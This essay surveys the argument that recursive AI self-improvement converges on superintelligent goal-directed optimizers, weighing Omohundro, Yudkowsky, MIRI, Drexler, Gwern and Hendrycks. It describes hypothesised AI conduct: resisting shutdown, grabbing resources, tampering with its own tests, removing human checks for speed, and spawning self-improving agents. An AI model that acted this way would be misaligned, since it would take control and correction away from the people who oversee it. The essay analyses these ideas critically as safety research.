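# Whether AI systems that design better AI would converge on superintelligent goal-directed optimizers

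## The question and the argument in steps

Designing AI is intellectual work, and AI systems now do part of it. If they become good enough to design their own successors, they will look for designs more capable than themselves, much as AI companies do today. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, this search would tend to produce a system that is far more intelligent than any person and chooses actions by how well their results serve some goal. This tendency is called convergence because the search is supposed to end in the same kind of system whoever runs it and wherever it starts. Others think the search could produce very capable AI of a different kind or stop making progress, or that the AIs running it would have reasons to stop.

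*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small version of the search that already exists. Each time Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, releases a new one, its staff give the model code that trains a small AI and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Now suppose the task is to improve the whole design of the next Claude, and the measure of success is ability at nearly everything, including designing the next Claude. What sort of system would result after many rounds?

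### The loop

A capability search is any process, run by people or by AI, that produces candidate AI designs and keeps those that score higher on some measure of ability. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), an engineering paper on AI agents that redesign themselves, gives three requirements for an automated version. The changes must be proposed by an AI-driven process, not random tinkering. Feedback from an external task must influence which modified versions are kept, and those versions must be available as starting points for later rounds. An AI's successor is the improved system that it designs, trains or turns itself into.

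Recursive self-improvement asks for more than repetition. It is a loop in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier to find. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where k counts the rounds, X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on it, and I is the improver, meaning the whole mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. If I stays the same, X can get better for a long time without any recursion. A model might improve at law exams every month and be no better at designing models. The loop becomes recursive when the improver is one of the things that improve.

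Recursive self-improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, so despite its name it does not require one AI to rewrite itself (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats "self" as a purely structural term and describes three routes. AI can write better code and design better hardware for the next generation. It can produce tools, proofs and data that later systems reuse. Or many AIs can divide the work and use the resources this frees to grow and specialize further. A single program editing its own source code is a special case of the first route.

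Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organizations of humans, in nearly all cognitive work. Under Genewein and colleagues' standard, such a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who use 2010 technology and spend ten years on a single problem. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

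### Two meanings of "optimizer"

Researchers use "optimizer" for two different things, and a good deal of disagreement about convergence comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "optimizer" concerns what happens inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap does not qualify just because it keeps water in a bottle, since its designer did the searching. Likewise, training optimizes neural networks that classify images, but most of them do not run a search themselves. Training could, however, favour a network that runs a planning procedure nobody designed, because planning helps with its task. The paper calls the result a mesa-optimizer,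 though "learned optimizer" is a plainer name.

The other meaning concerns a system's effect on the world. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition weakly, because a barrier across the slope will stop it. If there is also a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the barrier no longer matters much, since the robot can lift the ball over it. A tree is also an optimizing system, because it keeps growing towards full size after a branch is cut off, even though no part of it compares options and picks the best.

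The tree shows that steering can happen without internal search. A program that searches for a proof and then halts is the reverse case, since it searches by an objective but doesn't steer anything in the outside world. Here, "optimizer" refers to the inner mechanism, a system that picks actions or plans by how well their predicted results score on some objective. "Goal-directed" describes a system that keeps steering towards a particular outcome and changes its methods when obstacles appear. This is narrower than Flint's "optimizing system", which includes trees, because a tree has only a limited ability to get around obstacles. Flint also notes that changing a few memory registers could give the robot a different target, whereas redirecting a tree would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

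Hubinger argued on the podcast AXRP that a model's internal workings matter even to people who only care about its behaviour. Two models can behave identically throughout training, one because it searches for ways to reach an objective and the other because it has learned a set of rules of thumb, and then act very differently in a situation neither has met. The convergence argument predicts systems that both search internally and steer outcomes toward a goal, and evidence for one of these properties is not automatically evidence for the other.

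### Good's argument of 1965

The argument goes back to a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

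Good's paragraph contains only part of the modern claim. Even if a machine could design a better one, it would remain unclear how much better the new machine would be and how much harder the next improvement would be. Yudkowsky, who quotes the paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turns it into a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its gains in further thinking. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that John von Neumann had drawn a similar distinction in the 1940s between machines below some critical size, which can build only simpler machines, and machines above it, for which the process can become explosive. Good also left open what the later machines would be like, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", and the claim that they would converge on goal-directed optimizers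 is a guess of that kind.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the convergence argument goes like this:

1. AI becomes able to do AI design.
2. Gains feed further gains, well past human level.
3. The most capable designs within reach are goal-directed optimizers.
4. Capability search finds them.
5. Those who run the search, human or AI, build and use them.

Step 1 covers more than writing code. AI design also includes deciding which experiments deserve the computing time and which results to trust.

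Step 2 is a claim about how fast the loop runs and how long it lasts. A loop can exist and still fade if each improvement takes more research than the last one saved. Growth models express this through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, an r above 1 would make each doubling arrive sooner than the one before.

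Step 3 is about the space of possible designs, whether or not anyone ever builds the relevant ones. Its best-known support is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that advanced AI systems will tend to become rational pursuers of goals. Much of the debate uses the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest expected number. A coherence argument holds that an agent whose choices fit no such function can make choices that guarantee a loss, and so has reason to change.

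Step 4 can be false even if step 3 is true. Practical search methods might never reach the best design, or the measure used to compare designs might reward something else. Step 4 could also hold without anyone intending it, if training for hard tasks produces learned optimizers. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav adds a link back to step 2, writing that the more intelligent an AI becomes, the better it can search the space of optimization algorithms. It may therefore find designs that today's methods would miss.

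Step 5 brings in choice. Somebody has to build the thing, and then put it to work, knowing more or less what it is.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed. Each supports a different step of the argument, so a reader can find one persuasive and the other two weak. Coherence arguments support step 3, the possibility that training may produce goal-directed systems nobody meant to create supports step 4, and the economic value of goal-directed behaviour supports step 5.

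### How strong is the conclusion?

People who say that AI "would converge" on goal-directed superintelligence may be making any of three claims.

The most ambitious argument is that convergence follows from what capability is. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, names this idea and illustrates it with a program that learns to label data. If some examples are inherently ambiguous, the program cannot reach perfect accuracy by labeling alone, but it could by tampering with the test so that every example has the same label. On a strong version of the thesis, even this program would tamper, given enough capacity and enough pressure to score well. Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong and that a system may need a certain degree of rationality before it seeks more.

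Some definitions of intelligence nearly imply the conclusion. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide, measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that plans for the greatest expected reward, so the most capable system by this measure is an optimizer by construction. But no computer can run AIXI, so the definition does not settle step 3, which concerns designs within reach.

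A more modest claim is that convergence is the likely result of present incentives. People have goals, and systems that pursue those goals for them are useful, so people will build them. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah said this was the argument they found convincing. Krueger agreed that incentives were the larger source of risk but wanted to keep this argument separate from convergent rationality. The distinction matters because laws, treaties and changes in customer demand can alter incentives but can't change a fact about the nature of capability.

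The weakest claim, that such an outcome is possible but avoidable, may still justify a lot of caution. Abram Demski argued in the same discussion that taking the worry seriously should require much less evidence than dismissing it.

### What the goals would be

None of the five steps concerns whether the resulting goals are good. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate why that is a separate question with an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record will look the same either way. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A superintelligent optimizer could likewise have the objective its designers wanted, a slightly different one, or one nobody would have chosen.

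Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as resources and continued existence. It is easy to confuse with the convergence at issue here, but it concerns how goal-directed systems would behave once they exist, while the five steps concern whether such systems would come to exist.

### Who denies which step

Those who think that greater capability brings goal pursuit with it accept all five steps and rely mostly on step 3. If being very capable is largely a matter of pursuing goals well, a search for capable systems will almost certainly find ones that pursue goals.

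People who argue from competition also accept all five steps, but they rely mainly on step 5. They think someone will build agents because agents help win customers and wars. Anyone who believes that developers could jointly refrain from building agents rejects step 5, but can accept the first four.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictures superintelligence as a growing collection of AI services rather than as a rational, utility-directed agent. These services perform bounded tasks on request, which can include AI development, and have no continuing aims of their own. On this view, steps 1 and 2 hold but step 3 does not, because the services together could provide superintelligent ability. A search for ability therefore need not lead to agents, though people could still build them.

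In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) denies step 5 when an AI runs the search. Salib grants that self-improvement may be technically easy, but argues that an improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans, so the original would have good reason not to build it. This objection is hard to combine with Drexler's, because an AI can fear being displaced only if it has aims that a successor might frustrate, and a service has no aims.

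Doubts about steps 1 and 2 bear on all of these positions. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to hold and use an adequate description of its own workings, which they think current language models lack. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI assistance already speeds up Anthropic's progress, but objects that gains on tasks a machine can grade do not imply gains in everything else the loop would need. If that is right, the search would stall before it could converge on any kind of system.

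## The case that greater capability brings goal pursuit with it

Suppose the loop does not stall, and AI systems go on designing better AI systems for many rounds. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes AI easier to predict, because very different starting designs would all end up as the same kind of system. He argued this even though he recognized that someone who understands today's version of an AI may not understand the version it turns itself into. On his view, becoming more capable and becoming better at pursuing goals are largely the same process.

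### Removing waste

Omohundro, whose company was trying to build a self-improving AI, took his picture of the end point from economics. A rational economic agent has a utility function for its preferences and a separate set of probabilities for its beliefs. It chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ P(s | a) U(s)

where s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s if it takes action a, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The utility function of a chess program might simply be the number of games it wins.

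Omohundro had to explain why a neural network or a theorem prover would come to maximize expected utility. John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and later theorists had derived the expected utility formula from axioms about rational choice. Omohundro doubted that this would explain much about an AI that had developed in some complicated way, since such an AI has no particular reason to follow the axioms. He therefore asked what the AI would lose by breaking them. Everything an AI does uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. Omohundro defines a "vulnerability" as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the AI's own point of view.

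His example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person would always rather be in another city, so they keep driving around the San Francisco Bay, using up time and fuel and ending up where they began. No utility function describes these preferences, because it would have to give the preferred city in each pair a higher number, which would make Palo Alto's number higher than itself.

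Omohundro considered two other kinds of vulnerability more important, one involving bets with known odds, as in roulette, and the other involving bets where people have to judge the odds themselves, as in a horse race. An agent whose choices are inconsistent can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. According to the theorem he relied on, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave like a rational economic agent, though critics dispute how much this implies about real machines.

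People are intelligent and don't behave like rational economic agents, so Omohundro needed to explain why AI would be different. He described a bird that took its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have had more offspring and the habit would have died out. Evolution corrects only the faults that actual circumstances expose, whereas a self-improving AI could consider situations it has never met and remove the faults that would harm it there. Much of the argument depends on this contrast, which holds only for an AI that can find its own faults and fix them without creating new ones, an ability that even an AI that is very good at chemistry might lack.

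Omohundro expected that once a system is a rational economic agent, it will show four "drives", almost regardless of its goal. The efficiency drive leads it to make better use of the resources it has. An AI could divide memory and processing power among its parts so that a little more would be worth the same to each, just as a body with limited room should balance the sizes of its heart and lungs. The self-preservation drive leads a chess program, for example, to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games. The acquisition drive leads a system to seek more matter, energy and space, which help with nearly any goal, so someone might build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". The creativity drive leads it to look for new ways to raise its utility, and he thought this could give rise to music, love and poetry.

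These drives are default pressures that an explicit goal can override, with some loss. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) likewise defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In that paper's account, systems that seek goals have a drive to improve themselves, and self-improvement then pushes them to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which would make their goal pursuit more consistent. But this cycle starts with a system that already seeks goals.

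Omohundro's argument covers AI that works on itself. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an undated page from a website of explanations about AI alignment, gives another argument for a similar conclusion. An agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival may have been through a great deal of optimization before anyone switched it on, because the practical ways of producing such an agent involve a lot of it. If not, the agent could optimize itself afterwards. Either would make it highly optimized. To avoid both, developers would need to get a powerful AI by running an algorithm they already knew with a lot of computing power, and then stop it from modifying itself or creating other agents. According to Arbital, preventing self-optimization looks harder, because it takes more control over the AI.

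One reader objected on the page that the first route was not obvious, since a powerful but limited AI might not have needed such strong and general optimization. Something can also be highly optimized without being an optimizer, like the bottle cap. The page assumes the AI is an agent, so its argument doesn't depend on showing that strong optimization produces an optimizer, but a forecast about AI in general does.

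### The pit of generality

Neither Omohundro nor Arbital identifies a level of ability at which the process would take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to identify one in September 2021, in a written exchange that Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky later published. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety work, described Yudkowsky as believing that there is a "pit of generality" in the space of possible minds. On this view, an AI that gets close enough to the edge will keep improving, with catastrophic results.

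The two of them agreed on three terms. "The slide" is a period in which AI becomes strange and impressive as developers scale it up. "The edge" is the point at which an AI can get itself the rest of the way to superintelligence, and "the fall" is what happens next. Yudkowsky was confident that a long enough slide ends in a fall. He considered the slide's speed a separate question that his view did little to settle, though he could imagine the slide taking months or perhaps a couple of years. He did not expect the fall to take years. He admitted that the definitions were loose enough that someone could later say the slide began in 2011.

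To estimate how capable an AI must be to improve itself to superintelligence, Yudkowsky imagined von Neumann with a few of software's advantages. This von Neumann could think at high speed, read his own source code and test changes on branches of himself. Yudkowsky thought he could very likely reach superintelligence, unless fear of damaging his own goals made him more cautious. Yudkowsky had little doubt that a mind well above that level could do it. He was steadily less sure about minds below it, though he thought less brilliant people might also succeed, as might an AI duller than a person if its parts were easier to test separately. He warned against treating his uncertainty as evidence that AI must far exceed human ability before it can improve itself to superintelligence.

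Tallinn accepted much of this but wondered why humans had not fallen in. Natural selection would favour a superintelligence that cared only about making copies of itself, yet humans have stayed near the edge for at least ten thousand generations. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution may have run out of small, useful steps before humans got far enough, or that the people who invent things like science may capture too little of the value they create. Or humans may be falling in now, by building AI. These answers explain how a pit could exist despite human history, but they aren't evidence that one does. Tallinn also pointed out that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in board games, which Yudkowsky called the "#1 argument" for a relatively slow takeoff.

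Yudkowsky was unsure about much of what would come before the fall. He said that, five years beforehand, he could not have predicted when AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, would arrive. His view also allowed for a long period in which partly capable versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, affected the world in odd ways.

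All of this concerns how far AI would improve, which is step 2 of the argument and a separate claim from the connection between ability and goals. In a conversation with Ngo the same month, Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement and consequentialism "very different notions". By consequentialism he meant choosing outputs based on what they lead to, and he considered it the simpler of the two.

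Tallinn asked whether cognition without goals is a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky replied that it never quite becomes one, "but the more you understand cognition, the weirder it sounds". A pocket calculator does useful work without pursuing a goal. But a big human-level task breaks down into many smaller ones, and he thought some of these would require starting from a desired result and searching for a way to produce it.

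### Long tasks and persistence

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) similarly links goal pursuit to the ability to complete long tasks. It defines an AI's behaviour as goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world so as to bring about a specific long-term outcome, a definition that doesn't refer to feelings or desires. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing".

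MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish always plays to win, whatever its opponent does, but it is very flexible about how. When an opponent blocks one plan it switches to another, and it prepares for obstacles that have not appeared yet. An AI in charge of a large engineering project would meet so many surprises that its original plan would fail, probably many times. To finish anyway, it would need to be good at anticipating obstacles and getting around them, and it would have to keep using that skill instead of giving up or getting distracted. MIRI concludes that goal-orientation is "very close to necessary" for superintelligence, though not sufficient, since Stockfish has it and is not a superintelligence.

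If this is right, AI should look more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks. MIRI notes that people who found ChatGPT unmotivated also found it bad at things like writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing. OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term thinking and planning than earlier models, also acted more tenaciously. These observations fit the claim, but MIRI points out that the leading companies are deliberately trying to produce goal-oriented behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether greater ability alone would have made the models tenacious.

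Stockfish also shows how narrow persistence can be. It will defend a hopeless position to the last move, but it does nothing to stop someone from closing the program, because it represents only chess positions. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people who want to shut it down or change its goals as obstacles. To do that, the AI would need a model of the world that includes itself and those people, and a goal that extends beyond its current task. An AI running an engineering project would need much of that model to do its job, but it is harder to see why it would need a goal that extends beyond the job.

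*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that goal-directedness is "inextricable from general intelligence". The post treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, much as a set of rules for handling data either can or can't carry out every possible computation. In its account, each step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, and reasoning without an objective would be like running a search with no query. But the post also says that a general intelligence need not have a fixed goal and that its reasoning can serve arbitrary objectives. A system that takes up a new objective with every request and drops it afterwards is close to what Drexler calls a service. Even this strong version of the argument therefore doesn't show that AI would have lasting aims of its own.

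The post says it does not speak for Yudkowsky, whose own claims are more qualified. In a September 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that "very very little is universally necessary" across all possible designs. He was predicting what the first methods that work would produce by default.

### Plans that work

Ngo suggested that developers might avoid goal pursuit by building an AI that only gives advice, writing plans for hypothetical situations without carrying them out. He argued that such a system would reason about how to reach goals without acting to achieve any. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but he thought it would be very close to a dangerous design, because someone could give the planner a description of the real world as its hypothetical situation without changing anything else.

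To separate the danger from any motive, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a time machine that does not think but produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, the machine will produce an output that kills them. It is dangerous without wanting anything, because some effective ways of getting paperclips are deadly. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the dangerous thing is "the work you're trying to do", however it gets done.

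Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debate, gave the more ordinary example of a start-up plan that makes its founders rich and admired nearly every time anyone follows it, whatever their competitors do. To work that reliably, the plan must include ways to notice problems and recover from them, perhaps with superhumanly good advice on finding and exploiting rivals' weaknesses. Soares said that "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition," meaning that the plan would need these features whether it came from an agent or from a program that predicts text.

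A good plan also must not work against itself. Suppose an AI trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple. Yudkowsky thought that training on hard enough tasks would gradually remove losses like this, leaving behaviour that roughly fits a utility function. This resembles Omohundro's argument, except that training makes the repairs, so the AI never has to inspect itself.

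Yudkowsky thought training was unlikely to produce this ability in one useful field and leave it out everywhere else. He compared that to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Someone with enough understanding could build one deliberately, but the first red-car driver that training produces will probably drive blue cars too. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where he thought a program might plausibly become superhuman at formal proofs without becoming an agent. He considered science more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to distinguish between them.

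Ngo doubted that the skills were so closely tied. He said that people seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, and that developers could train AI mainly to understand things and answer questions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning while showing very little agency. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorized a huge number of shallow patterns. He suspected that scaling up such models would not by itself produce AGI, though he said he could be wrong. As GPT-3's successors become more capable, either they are learning the deeper problem-solving patterns Yudkowsky had in mind, or ability and goal pursuit are easier to separate than he thought.

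Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of these points as his main argument, because he tends to explain whatever the other person is stuck on.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes the argument about plans further with a story about a language model. The model has no wants, no memory between questions, and can produce only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code.

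A sensible user would not run the program. If someone runs it, it may crash or place many orders. But one copy of the model might detect that the copies are badly coordinated and write code to fix that. Other copies might improve on the fix, until a large collection of programs was improving itself and working only on paperclips. Nobody trained the model to start this process, and it wrote the program because the program was a good answer to the question. In the title, the tiger is the ability to find very good answers, and agents are dangerous because they are often among those answers.

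If someone asked the model in this story for a better AI researcher instead of more paperclips, it might well recommend building an agent, even though it had no aims of its own. A search run entirely by services could then lead to agents. However, the story assumes that each step after the first succeeds, and somebody still has to run the program. The post grants that without an agent it is "easier to abstain", but argues that the safer options also lead to danger. For example, the model could help people make much better computers, which would make it easier for someone else to build a dangerous AI.

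### What the arguments assume and what they derive

Omohundro argues that if an AI already prefers some outcomes to others, and can find and repair whatever wastes its resources, its choices will become consistent, meaning that they fit a utility function. This argument can't explain why the AI would have preferences about the outside world. A program that rates chess positions and shuts down after each game could be perfectly consistent and never seek anything beyond the board.

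MIRI and Yudkowsky argue that AI systems will pursue goals because their work requires it. In their view, a system that succeeds at long, unpredictable tasks has to persist and correct course, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Both assume that a single system would do such a task from start to finish, and that the tasks people care about are hard enough to require this. Soares suspected that Ngo might accept the whole argument about strong plans and still think that plans that are weaker and less focused on a single goal would be enough.

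The pit of generality is mostly an assumption. Yudkowsky gives reasons why an AI at von Neumann's level could improve itself, but whether it would then keep improving until it reached superintelligence depends on how hard each further step is.

None of these arguments shows that the outcome is inevitable. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* claims that all models will end up killing people with agents, whatever they start out as, but supports this only with imagined scenarios. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%", but only if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. That figure also depends on the claims that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals and could overpower humanity. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development by tracking the hardware, confining the work to a limited number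 of monitored sites and preparing to shut it down. It does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, because a cautious project that stops does not prevent others from continuing.

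## The case that competition favours agents, and whether developers could refrain

Even if MIRI and Yudkowsky are wrong, and an AI could be superintelligent without pursuing goals, people might still build goal-directed AI because it is more useful. This claim is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's because it relies on ordinary facts about customers and rivals. But people could make it false by changing the rules they compete under.

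### From tools to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the driver the best one. Such a tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its data, and explains the result to a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Because only the last step differs, Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool, and he expected AGI to be a tool.

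Gwern objects that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver asks for directions in order to reach the destination. Once an AI is fast, the person who checks its answers also becomes the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the possible speedup. If a person's part takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed by speeding up its AI, which is a serious handicap against a firm with no overseer.

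Human checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check the result. Skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the next AI does the job in one hour, skipping the check saves half.

A person working with an AI may also have less and less to add. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as small as a wrong click, increasingly decided the games. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. In business, someone reviewing an AI's plan may notice a problem that nobody thought to tell the AI about, such as a promise the owner once made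 to a supplier.

Gwern argues that agents would also be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions, because a system that makes good choices about how to learn, such as which examples to learn from, will learn more from the same resources. Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 are labelled "low" below an unknown cut-off and "high" above it, and a program has to find the cut-off to within a small error ε. If it sees labels for random numbers, it needs roughly 1/ε of them. If it can pick the numbers, it can halve the remaining range each time by asking about the midpoint, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. To get within a thousandth, it needs about ten labels instead of about a thousand.

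The same reasoning applies to how long a system thinks about each question, how it sets up its own training and how its network is built. It also applies to actions in an environment. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games of Go, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained.

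Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The reason is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, not the cost of building them, and Gwern grants that agents can be harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. It also doesn't establish how large the advantage is, and it could be zero.

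The essay's broad definition of an action is a bigger problem for the convergence argument. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Attention makes a network more capable, but it doesn't give the network a goal to pursue in the world. Even a trading program that acts too fast for anyone to watch may only be able to place orders within set limits. The argument about learning therefore supports the prediction that AI will make more of its own decisions, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will have lasting aims.

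The argument about speed and cost comes closer to showing that competition favours the kind of agent MIRI describes. A customer who pays an AI to finish a month-long project without help is paying for that agent's persistence, at least for that month. But neither this argument nor MIRI's engineering example settles whether the AI would care about anything after the project. Drexler thinks narrow services would win economically despite the advantages of agents.

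*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks an AI tool for the best plan their resources allow, that plan may be to let the AI act. The AI is one of those resources, along with money, energy and influence, and it may be the most effective one. The user could rule out such plans and accept a worse one, but that is harder if a competitor doesn't do the same.

### Selection among AI systems

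Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, treats this competition as a case of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how widely their owners spread. AI development has all three, since companies produce many models, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of those that do well. If companies that let AI make decisions alone outperform companies whose AI waits for approval, AI that acts alone will spread even if nobody decided that it should. Hendrycks also expected selection to favour systems that are good at getting themselves kept and copied, whether or not this is good for people.

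Others have since argued against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, such as making paperclips. They claim that selection limits what a superintelligence could want, because goals that reward getting smarter, keeping options open and learning about the world give an agent an advantage over its rivals. On this view, an agent that cared only about paperclips would lose to one that cared about becoming more intelligent.

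Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that it concerns which minds are possible, not which will be common. A paperclip maker is a possible design even if nobody builds it or it would lose to something else. Even the strong form of the thesis, on which such a mind is no harder to design than its goal is to specify, makes no prediction about which minds would win a competition. This seems right as a defence of orthogonality. But convergence is a forecast about which systems will exist, so selection can support it without showing that any design is impossible.

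Selection also needs rivals, so an AI that controlled everything might keep a strange goal for a very long time. People who stress selection answer that even such an AI has to deal with surprises, errors and great distances, and that it will stagnate and break up, as empires have, if it stops becoming more intelligent. If so, selection would eventually resume, though perhaps long after the question mattered to us.

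For now, people do most of the selecting, so AI development looks more like breeding than natural selection. Dog breeders have favoured animals that are useful and don't bite. AI customers likewise want agents that get things done, but they'll stop paying for an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files. This kind of selection favours autonomy only as far as buyers want it. It also doesn't select against faults that buyers don't notice, and they will notice fewer if they stop checking the work.

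### What companies build and sell

Leading developers have moved a long way towards agents in a few years, and agents already run part of the search for better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act as agents in any coherent way, and that today's situation is totally different. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

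AI companies are building agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they are doing so because users want agents and agents make business sense. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would come to pursue goals as they became more capable even if companies weren't aiming for that, but the commercial explanation doesn't depend on this view.

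Anthropic's pitch to investors also gives some indication of what AI companies hope to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. That figure comes from a sales pitch rather than actual sales, but it is far larger than what the world spends on software, so it makes sense only if customers will pay for AI to do work that they now pay people to do. An agent that finishes the job can do much more of that work than a chatbot that waits for the next question.

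Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have said they don't want to automate everything. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from their statement of the company's goals, and it also describes AI as moving well beyond simple chatbots to agents. A company can sincerely not want to automate everything and still automate a bit more each year because its customers ask for it.

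Recent results also bear on Gwern's claim that agents are more intelligent as well as more useful. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that earned a reward. Some critics of Gwern think that most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, and that agents will be a thin layer on top of a large model that only predicts.

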